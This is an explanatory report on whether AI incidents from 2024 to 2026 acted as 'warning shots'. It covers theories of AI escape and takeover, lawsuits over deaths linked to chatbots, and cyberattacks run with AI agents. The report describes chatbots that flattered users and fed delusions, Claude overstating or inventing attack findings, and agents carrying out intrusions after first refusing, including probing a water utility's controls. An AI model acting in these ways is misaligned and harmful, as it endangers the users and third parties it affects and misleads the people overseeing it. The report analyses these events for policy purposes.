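# Has there been an AI warning shot? Incidents, public opinion and political response, 2024–2026

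## What a warning shot is, and which plans depend on one

An AI warning shot is an event, short of catastrophe, that convinces many people that advanced AI is dangerous and leads to effective action. The metaphor comes from the military, where a soldier fires wide to make an approaching driver stop. In AI policy, the phrase comes up mostly in arguments about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers expect companies to build it without knowing how to control it, and they want governments to intervene first. Intervening would be expensive, and rival countries might not follow, so much of the hope for government action rests on an accident or attack that frightens everyone without destroying society. *Warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, states the assumption plainly: "We'll have some sort of warning shot and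 politicians will wake up." The essay then questions it, partly because political groups with separate news feeds may no longer see the same event.

The action in question is usually a halt or licensing. A halt is a binding national or international stop to the development of more capable AI. Licensing requires developers to get government permission before training or releasing certain models. Both would apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

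### How high the bar is

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made an early use of the phrase in *What failure looks like* (2019). The essay describes humans gradually losing control as companies and governments hand more and more work to AI systems. Some of these systems have learned to seek influence for its own sake, which is a form of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. Occasionally one of them fails badly, as when an automated corporation disappears with its money. Most people understand the general problem, but society may not respond "until we have a clear warning shot", because nobody can pin down how large the risk is and fixing it may be expensive. Christiano adds that if engineers are good at catching small failures early, there may be no medium-sized failures to learn from.

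Christiano did not say how clear the shot had to be. Daniel Kokotajlo set a threshold in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (2020). The event must change the minds of more than half of the relevant people (in governments, AI research and so on) who had doubted or dismissed existential risk from AI, the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Kokotajlo's example was an AI about as capable as a very smart politician, which escapes, tries to take over the world and gets only as far as North Korea. One reader objected that COVID-19 would probably fail this test as a warning about pandemics. Kokotajlo conceded that events which convince a tenth of sceptics matter too, and that a series of minor incidents might have the same effect as one large one.

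A later proposal applies the test to lawmakers instead of sceptics, and counts a shot as convincing if more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. This is harder to meet, since a minister can come to believe in the danger and still prefer that another country stop first. The reference entry on the EA Forum is stricter about the event itself, defining a warning shot as a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk by raising concern about future catastrophes. It calls anything milder a "warning sign". A "fire alarm" is a warning sign that makes the danger common knowledge, so that everybody knows that everybody else knows. Some safety researchers use "warning shot" much more loosely, for any obvious real-world harm that a deployed model causes through the failure in question. That excludes bad behaviour in laboratory tests but doesn't require anyone to change their mind.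 Campaigners use the term even more loosely. The Future of Life Institute headed its August 2026 newsletter "The most urgent warning shot yet", implying there had been others.

Kokotajlo's bar and the policymaker bar both measure what people believe or want, so an event could clear either one without producing any law. Plans for a halt need a galvanizing event, meaning one that produces action nobody would otherwise have taken, and not only attention or alarm.

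### Whether to expect one

Kokotajlo thought a dramatic warning shot unlikely because an AI would have to be capable enough to do frightening damage but not capable enough to succeed at a takeover, and that range may be narrow. A system in that range would probably realize it and wait. Kokotajlo gave roughly a 5% chance that an AI would risk an escape attempt and only partly succeed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a similar view in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Any disaster people survive will therefore come from a fairly weak system, and people may draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, AI companies could answer that the real danger was bad users,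 and that the world urgently needs better AI for pandemic defence.

The opposing argument is that this picture wrongly treats AI as a single patient planner. Developers often retrain and replace their models, so a model that expects to lose its goals in the next round has a reason to act early, even if clumsily. Capabilities are also uneven, so a system that is brilliant at one task may misjudge another and reveal its aims. Since 2025, several AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on computers with little supervision) have broken out of tests, which supports this side only on the narrow point that clumsy failures happen. Yudkowsky and Soares have a stronger case on whether anyone acts on such failures.

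### Eight criteria

In 2026 a group of writers who favour a halt tried to work out what an event would need to succeed as a warning shot. They listed eight criteria and graded several hypothetical disasters on seven of them as pass, uncertain or fail. They didn't grade the last one because it depends more on the political setting than on the event.

- *Likely*: the event is plausible given what people know now. A cyberattack on infrastructure qualifies easily, since attackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015 without any help from AI agents.
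- *Timely*: it comes while prevention is still possible. A severe pandemic might fail here, because it could overwhelm governments while AI development carried on.
- *Visceral*: people feel it. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, did no physical damage but caused panic buying and queues at petrol stations.
- *Sudden*: there is a recognisable moment. Armed robots have reached the battlefield in small steps, and no single step has shocked the world.
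- *Unexpected*: the event goes beyond what the audience already thought plausible. Experts have predicted AI-assisted hacking for years, so an ordinary case changes few minds.
- *Attribution*: people see AI as the cause. An engineered virus might carry no trace of the AI that helped to design it.
- *Backlash*: the event turns people against further AI development. Generals who watch AI speed up their targeting tend to want more of it.
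- *Response availability*: a worked-out policy is ready and has well-placed advocates. A draft licensing bill with sponsors in the legislature would do.

For attribution, whom or what people hold responsible matters more than the true cause. They may blame the user, an attacker, the company or the AI system. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes a case in which patients in intensive care die in an event that AI may have caused. The public ends up arguing about end-of-life care, and worries less the next time something similar happens because it seems familiar. The essay concludes that people have to understand the danger beforehand to recognise an example of it.

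The criteria also conflict with each other. A pandemic would be extremely visceral but hard to attribute to AI. A cyberattack would be easier to attribute, but it would also supply an argument for buying AI defences. The writers conclude that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response. That conclusion calls for some caution, because they already wanted action now and the grades are their own judgement. They also give the criteria no weights, so it is unclear whether an event must pass all eight. One historical case suggests that it need not, because a strong score on response availability can apparently make up for very poor attribution. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that the United States answered the attacks of September 11 by toppling the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them. Some officials had wanted that war beforehand, and the attacks gave them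 an opportunity to pursue it.

### Gwern's objection

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen thinks the concept itself is faulty. *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, written in 2024, argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Two people can watch the same chatbot misbehave, and one sees a narrow escape while the other sees a small, easily fixed bug. Someone who promises to take AI risk seriously after a warning shot has therefore promised very little, because they haven't said what would convince them.

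Gwern's main example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in early 2023. Sydney could not carry out its threats, so people found them funny. They made memes and set the outbursts to music while Microsoft patched the product. Gwern expects most early warnings to go this way, because an AI too weak to do harm will look amateurish when it tries, and people will laugh as they would at a small child's death threat. Gwern links this to what accident investigators call normalization of deviance. Staff at a plant notice a fault, conclude that it is harmless because nothing bad follows, and run the plant with a slightly smaller safety margin. After an explosion, investigators find a long series of warnings. If AI incidents work like this, people should become less alarmed with each similar incident, which is called habituation.

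The usual reply is to fix the criteria in advance. Researchers could describe a specific observation to politicians or generals, such as a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of its developer's servers, and get them to agree that it would call for action. This removes the circularity, since anyone can check whether a model copied its weights. It deals less well with the psychological half of Gwern's argument, because a politician who agreed to a threshold can still decide, once a model crosses it, that the circumstances were special. We don't know whether prior agreements would hold under that pressure, though a binding rule with an automatic trigger would hold better than a promise.

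The objection is also weaker when the term is applied to past events. "I will worry when there is a warning shot" is circular, but "The event of last March was a warning shot" is a claim about opinion and legislation after the event, and evidence can show it to be false.

Gwern's own usage is narrow in another way, since it covers only events in which nothing bad happens and treats an event that kills people as simply a disaster. The EA Forum entry, by contrast, requires that something bad happen. The definition at the start of this section includes both near misses and deaths, provided that people draw a wider lesson and act on it.

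### Where the plans need political will

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research and advocacy group that Yudkowsky co-founded, has the most demanding plan. Its 2024 communications strategy aims to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. The plan needs political will from several rival governments at once, at the very start, and MIRI intends to create it by persuasion. MIRI acknowledges that this will be hard and notes that policymakers deal mostly in compromise, whereas it thinks nothing less than a shutdown will be enough. It does not want to wait because its research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at more than 90% without an aggressive near-term policy response.

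One variant of the halt has two stages. Governments first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI work, and later agree on an international halt. The first stage requires much less political will, because a government can build the switch without deciding to use it. An incident could then prompt governments to use it. But the researchers who propose this also describe a future in which the US government races to build advanced AI and control it alone, and a frightening demonstration of what AI can do might push a government toward that race instead of a halt.

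Licensing requires political will at a different point, before a crisis. In a 2024 consensus paper, a group of AI researchers asked governments to prepare to license the development of exceptionally capable models and to stop it if worrying capabilities appear. Strict requirements would take effect automatically when models reached set capability milestones, so a legislature would act once and would not have to act again during a crisis. The paper calls for that first step without waiting for an accident, based on expert warnings and the example of other safety-critical technologies.

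Early in 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, saw a decent chance that much more significant action would become necessary. But he made that action conditional on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today", along with enough detail about the danger to write sensible rules. An incident is the obvious source of such evidence, though laboratory tests could supply it too. There is a good case for waiting, since rules that lawmakers write before they understand a danger may miss it. The condition has the weakness that Gwern identified, which is that it sets no threshold, so two people who both accept it can disagree indefinitely about whether the evidence has met it.

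Yudkowsky and Soares flatly reject waiting for a warning shot. They think the existing warnings are enough and that a clearer one may never come. But they also think that if people inside governments had already prepared, politicians could use a minor AI disaster to speed up that effort and get superintelligence banned.

A 2026 essay, also titled *Warning shots*, is more optimistic that political will can build without a disaster. It calls the hope for a disaster "grim" and lists other sources of political will. Concern about AI has grown for more than 15 years and, in its author's experience, very fast since the start of 2026. Job losses could turn voters against AI even if no system ever escapes control. The essay also attributes public inaction more to inattention than to indifference, in which case open letters and minor incidents may be enough. The claim about growing concern is one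 person's impression, but it can be checked against polls that have asked the same questions for years.

### Four questions for the record

An event has to get through four stages to count as a warning shot, and it can fail at any of them.

1. Did the event get attention? News coverage and web searches give a rough measure, and they also show whether later incidents of the same kind drew less of it.
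2. Did people blame AI? If they blamed a careless user or a foreign hacker, the pressure for action will fall on users or hackers.
3. Did salience rise? Concern is how worried people say they are about AI when someone asks. Salience is how high the issue ranks among the things they care about, vote on or raise unprompted. A large majority can be concerned about AI while almost nobody votes on it, and politicians have more reason to respond to the votes.
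4. Did binding measures follow that would not have come anyway? A binding measure is a law, order or enforcement act that a company has to obey, as opposed to a voluntary commitment.

The last question is the hardest to answer, because nobody can observe the same year without the incident. A law that passes in the month after a disaster may have been in committee for two years. The useful evidence is whether lawmakers had a draft before the event, whether the text changed afterwards, whether lawmakers changed their votes, and whether the measure deals with the kind of failure that occurred.

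## Case reports: deaths linked to chatbots and the lawsuits that followed

In late 2024, families began suing AI companies over relatives who had died after long exchanges with chatbots. Few other AI incidents have led to new laws so quickly, or to laws that address the failure so directly. But these laws cover children, product safety and companion chatbots (those designed to act like a friend or partner), and none of them limits the development of more capable models.

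### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to a chatbot based on *Game of Thrones* on Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders. She alleged that the chatbot damaged Setzer's mental health and led to his death.

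Garcia's lawyers argued that Character.AI was a defective product. Technology companies prefer to call what they sell a service because, according to Futurism, product-liability claims apply only to products. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the entire suit. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of it go ahead. According to the Free Speech Center, she was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", though the company could invoke its users' right to receive that output. She dismissed a claim about emotional distress but kept Google in the case. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, called her First Amendment analysis cursory and noted that the company had no automatic right to appeal at that point.

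No higher court reviewed the ruling, because the defendants settled in January 2026. According to ABC 17 News, court documents show that they also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case. The first major case therefore ended with only an early ruling from a trial judge and no finding on why Setzer died.

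### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that joined it

Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The parents allege that ChatGPT isolated Adam from the people close to him. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become and let them continue, because the company put engagement ahead of safety.

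The Raines' main legal theory is strict product liability, for defective design and failure to warn. Under this theory, a family can win by showing that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, without proving that OpenAI was careless. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law-journal article, applies this test to the Raine case. The parents also brought claims for negligence, unfair business practices and wrongful death.

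Seven more suits followed on November 6, 2025. Four concern people who died by suicide: Zane Shamblin, Joe Ceccanti, Amaurie Lacey and Joshua Enneking. The other three come from adults who survived what they describe as delusions that ChatGPT caused or fed. A petition to combine these suits with the Raines' lists the design features that the plaintiffs blame: ChatGPT remembered intimate details, imitated human empathy, flattered users and agreed with them, kept conversations going, and was available at any hour. All eight cases involve GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and harm in or after April 2025. Only two of the eight, Raine and Lacey, involve minors.

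In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California granted the petition for coordination and brought twelve suits together in San Francisco (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI supported the move, and the Raines, who had sued first, opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases, including theirs, until a new trial judge took over.

Families continued to file lawsuits in 2026. In May, the parents of Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as a "drug coach", according to the Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026). In October, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued over his suicide. The San Francisco cases were still pending on December 1, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described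 families waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

### Harm to people other than the user

In some of the later suits, the victim was not the person talking to the chatbot. These cases are closer to the usual worry about advanced AI, because the people harmed never agreed to the risk.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and directed them at Adams (Fortune, 2025). This case is among the twelve in San Francisco. Soelberg's own estate later brought a separate federal suit, which OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or put on hold because it overlapped with the San Francisco case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 and, according to Courthouse News, accused the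 company of "repeatedly" misstating the law. The ruling concerned only which court should hear the dispute, not whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

The court acted much faster in a stalking case. In April 2026 an anonymous woman sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had helped her former boyfriend write false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. Within days a judge ordered the company to keep it blocked and to hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order is binding but applies only to a single account.

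The largest group of third-party suits concerns the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. Families filed seven suits in April. Their central claim, Michigan Public (2026) reported, is that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and never told the authorities. The complaints allege that OpenAI's leadership overruled a recommendation to notify the Canadian police and closed the account instead, and that the shooter then opened another. According to Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that also represents the Raines, OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Altman has apologised publicly. The unsettled legal questions are whether the company had a duty to report and whether a report would have prevented the attack.

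Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI and became the first state to sue it (Rinkerman, 2026). Eight more states sued on October 14, 2026. Their two main claims are that OpenAI advertised its products as safe when they were harmful, and that it collected children's data without proper consent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). States had recently settled similar claims with Meta over social media.

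### Whether the chatbots caused the deaths

No court has found that a chatbot caused any of these deaths. A complaint is one side's account, and lawyers choose which messages to quote. The chat logs are unusually good evidence of what the product did, since most accidents leave no transcript, but they are much weaker evidence of what would have happened without it. Suicide usually has several causes, and heavy chatbot use before a death could be a symptom of existing distress, a cause of the death, or both.

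The number of cases is also weak evidence of whether ChatGPT affects the suicide rate. The petition cites OpenAI's figure of more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. At the worldwide suicide rate of roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year, a group that size would have around 60,000 suicides a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. A few dozen lawsuits can't show whether the true number is higher or lower. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not use ChatGPT, or the same population before and after a change to it.

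The first eight cases all involve GPT-4o and allege harm from April 2025 or later. This pattern would be expected if GPT-4o was unusually dangerous, but it could also reflect how the lawyers selected cases, because a court will only combine suits that share questions of fact or law. In the Habib case, Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the groups representing the family, says that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. Failing to find another cause is some evidence that the chatbot played a part, but not proof, because investigators can miss things.

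None of this clears the companies, because a design can be unsafe even if nobody can prove that it caused a particular death. Regulators often act on that basis.

### How lawmakers and companies responded

Regulators and lawmakers acted before the courts had decided the cases. About two weeks after the Raines sued, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots and protected children. The inquiry was a study and did not itself require changes to any product. On September 16, 2025, Garcia and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, testified at a Senate hearing. In her written testimony, Garcia (2025) objected to a chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

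California's governor signed SB 243 in October 2025. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell users they are talking to an AI when they might otherwise think it is human. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. On the same day, the governor vetoed a stricter bill, saying it might keep minors from using such tools at all.

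SB 243 probably would not have passed in this form without the deaths. Its sponsor introduced it in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued. Garcia campaigned for it, and its suicide procedure addresses the failure she alleged. The bill predates the Raine case, which may have helped it pass but did not prompt it.

Federal lawmakers got less done. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. It had not become law by the summer of 2026, when the House and Senate were heading for a dispute over children's online safety in general. The House passed a package by 267 votes to 117 but left out the "duty of care" that senators considered essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee then advanced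 four proposals, which also covered chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Senators had also introduced new bipartisan chatbot bills in June and July.

State legislatures continued to advance chatbot bills in 2026. In June, New York's legislature voted to bar companion chatbots for under-18s, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026) reported that Pennsylvania's House passed a children's chatbot safety bill in September, though a senior Republican objected that it was invasive. Legislators had introduced nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills by August, according to Ambrose's *How Policymakers Should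 (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), a report for a technology-policy think tank. Ambrose sees the bills as a familiar reflex to "protect the children" and thinks many of them copy measures that failed on social media, such as age checks and blanket bans.

Ambrose's point about copying helps explain the speed of the legislation. Parents' groups, lawyers and state attorneys general had spent years fighting social media companies. One of the two firms behind the first chatbot suits, the Social Media Victims Law Center, was founded in 2021 to do so. When the deaths occurred, these people already had legal theories, draft remedies and allies in both parties. Few AI incidents meet the criterion of response availability as well as these deaths did.

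The companies also changed their products. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and announced a system to estimate users' ages. In October 2025, a day after the GUARD Act was introduced, Character.AI said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats. Both companies acted voluntarily, but the lawsuits and likely legislation they faced probably influenced their decisions.

Most of the people in the first eight OpenAI cases were adults, while most of the later proposals protect minors. SB 243's suicide procedure covers users of any age, but a ban on companion chatbots for under-18s would not have applied to Shamblin, who was 23, or Ceccanti, who was 48. Legislators could probably agree most easily on protecting children.

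### A step toward frontier rules, or a diversion from them

Supporters of a halt or licensing could see all this as progress, because the suits challenge decisions that a licensing agency would also examine. The November 2025 plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings (Fortune, 2025). The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the trial would examine whether OpenAI had rushed out a dangerous product "to try to win the AI race". A lawyer in two of the October 2026 cases went further, saying that "the AI arms race must be stopped".

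Lawyers made these statements to the press, but legislatures have adopted narrower measures. A company can add break reminders, check ages and write a procedure for handling suicide risk, then train a far more capable model without asking anyone. Some of the bereaved want nothing broader. Habib's father said that AI will help to cure cancer and raise productivity, but "None of that happens in a chat with a fifteen-year-old." He objects to OpenAI letting its product talk to children, a view compatible with wanting AI development to go faster.

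The claim that these cases divert attention holds only if some legislature would have controlled frontier development had chatbots not distracted it. California is a counterexample, since its governor signed a frontier-model law two weeks before signing SB 243. In Congress, time spent on children's safety may well have crowded out other AI bills, but that dispute is mostly an old one about social media and would probably have taken up the time anyway.

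I can't rule out a link between the chatbot deaths and concern about frontier AI development, because the October 2026 state suits contain one. They put harm to children alongside "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or deceive their users, and cite OpenAI's own admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Iowa also brought a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, which goes beyond child safety to how the company develops its systems. The deaths gave the states a reason to sue OpenAI, but their claims about frontier development drew on agent misbehavior that had nothing to do with companion chatbots, and Iowa could not have brought its separate count without it.

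## Case reports: cyberattacks that people ran with AI agents

In the chatbot cases, families could blame the company behind the chatbot. After a cyberattack, there is also an attacker to blame. From late 2025, AI agents did most of the hands-on work in several attacks, though a person started each one.

### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic's November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of the targets.

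Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking into it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic inferred the percentage mainly from the speed and volume of requests, which at times reached several operations per second. This is good evidence that nobody was typing each instruction, but much weaker evidence for a precise share. The share depends on what one counts, since choosing a target takes a few minutes but matters more than thousands of routine commands.

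Outsiders could not check the estimate. Independent researchers disputed Anthropic's account because it included no technical indicators, which are traces that other defenders could look for in their own systems, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026). The account was also, in a way, an advertisement for Claude, since it described Claude doing the work of a team of hackers. But Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

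Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the authorities and affected organisations. A US House committee took testimony from the company at a hearing that December, but hearings are not binding.

### The Mexican government breach

The next large case left much better evidence. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI models to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found the attacker's conversations with Claude while searching public data for signs of recent hacking. The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, reports the theft of 150 gigabytes of data, including voter records and documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so that count must include duplicates, companies or people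 who have died.

Gambit estimated that the AI did about 75% of the work. It based this on the attacker's conversations and tools, which are better evidence than the speed of requests. Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent and later refused some demands, but it eventually ran thousands of commands on government networks.

Sources disagree on some details. OpenAI told Bloomberg that its tools had refused the attacker's requests, but the security company Dragos found that OpenAI's models had processed collected data and written up the results. Both could be true if the models refused some requests and accepted others. Check Point Research describes a single operator, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a small group. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a smaller role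 for the AI, helping the attackers troubleshoot problems. Gambit had a commercial reason to want attention. It had announced $61 million in funding the week before it disclosed the breach, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. That is a reason to check Gambit's figures, but not to dismiss the breach, because Dragos examined more than 350 of the recovered files itself.

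Mexican officials mostly denied the breach. The tax authority found no evidence of one in its access logs, the electoral institute identified no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco said that only federal networks were affected. Gambit lists all three as victims. The researchers called the breach a "wake-up call", but an agency can't easily demand new laws in response to a hack it denies. Anthropic and OpenAI took the firmest action by banning the accounts.

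The attacker also broke into the office network of a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment, but Claude identified one server as a possible route to the utility's control systems, classed it as a valuable target and tried to log in. An interrupted water supply would have alarmed people far more than stolen tax records, but every login attempt failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the controls.

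Dragos warned against hype. The attacker's methods were already public, and the AI applied them quickly, writing and revising tools in hours instead of days or weeks. Dragos had not seen agents disrupt infrastructure on their own in any real attack. But Claude also supplied knowledge of industrial systems that the attacker apparently lacked, so it is only partly reassuring that the methods were not new.

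### JadePuffer

In ransomware attacks, criminals encrypt a victim's data and demand payment to restore it. On July 1, 2026, the cloud-security company Sysdig reported what it called the first documented case of ransomware run from start to finish by an AI agent, and named the attacker JadePuffer. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) explains that the agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records on a company's database server, deleted the originals along with other databases, and left a ransom note. The agent never saved the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying.

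Sysdig did not estimate a percentage. It gave four reasons for thinking that a language model drove the attack:

- The attack code contained plain-language explanations of each step, which models write by habit and hackers rarely bother with.
- After a failed login, the agent diagnosed the fault and sent a working correction 31 seconds later.
- The agent acted on text in the target system in a way that required understanding it.
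- The ransom note gave a Bitcoin address that appears as an example in programming documentation, so a model may have reproduced it from its training data.

The fourth reason is weak because, as Clark concedes, the address could belong to the attacker. The other three are good evidence that a model wrote and adapted the code, but little evidence of what people did beforehand. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark says that a person set up the operation, provided its servers and chose the victim. A person had probably also obtained the password to the victim's database. "End to end" therefore describes only what happened after these preparations.

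Business Insider broke the story, and technology and security outlets followed. The Next Web published *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026), with "no human at the keyboard" also in the headline. Aaron Walton, an analyst at a rival security company, complained that such coverage had lost sight of the person behind the attack. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes him as saying that the attacker looked like an amateur, because losing the key defeats the purpose of a ransom. Walton worried that people would blame AI instead of the criminals using it. But if he is right about the attacker's skill, AI let an amateur wipe out a company's databases, which is a reason to worry about AI too.

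Sysdig did not name the victim and at that point knew of no others. That gave officials very little to respond to.

### The rise in autumn 2026

Until autumn 2026, most detailed accounts of AI-run attacks came from companies that sell AI or security products. Government agencies then began to report a broader rise. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with incidents in several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

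Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. It also reported that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of software flaws AI was uncovering. This may be compatible with the attacks the NCSC described in late November, because those attacks used old weaknesses, not newly discovered ones.

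Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI. But the figure covers all breaches by unauthorised access, whether or not they involved AI, and a single flaw in widely used software could also cause a sudden jump.

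Much of the concern centred on ARTEX, a free tool for testing an organisation's defences with AI agents. Attackers were misusing it within weeks of its release in July, and reportedly used it in an October attack on the European Commission. The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX in November, according to ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026). On December 5 the FBI warned more broadly that attackers had been using such tools against governments, police forces and infrastructure since at least October. It named no agencies and announced no arrests, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks of this kind.

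ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) notes that the FBI gave no count of incidents and that people still choose the targets. It also shows that these tools are hard to withdraw. ARTEX kept spreading after it disappeared from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, on October 8. A search of internet data up to late November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels, and 7,596 of them first appeared after the removal. Some belong to legitimate researchers.

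The agencies responded mainly with warnings and advice to potential victims. The NCSC found that attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses and that standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment in resilience. This is probably sound advice, but it puts pressure on IT departments and their budgets and none on AI developers.

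### Why a model with no victims got more attention

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

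Mythos Preview had no known victims, but it got more attention from officials than the Mexican breach did. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI would transform cyberattack and defence within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports similar concerns from China's top intelligence official and the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors global finance for the G20. Also in June, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two newer models. Mythos Preview was not the only cause, since other companies' models were improving too, but no comparable response followed the Mexican breach.

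The most likely reason is that officials thought their own countries were at risk. The Mexican breach was over before it became public, it happened in one country, and some of the victims denied it. A model that can exploit flaws in widely used software threatens banks and ministries everywhere. That threat is also harder to dismiss as the result of poor security, because even careful organisations may use the flawed software.

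Anthropic's decision was also a credible signal because holding back a product meant giving up sales, at least for a while, whereas Gambit and Sysdig stood to gain business from their disclosures. It was somewhat less credible because a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive to customers. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

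Officials could also ask Anthropic who had access to the model, test it or restrict it. They could do less after the Mexican breach, because the attacker was unidentified and the attacker's accounts were already closed.

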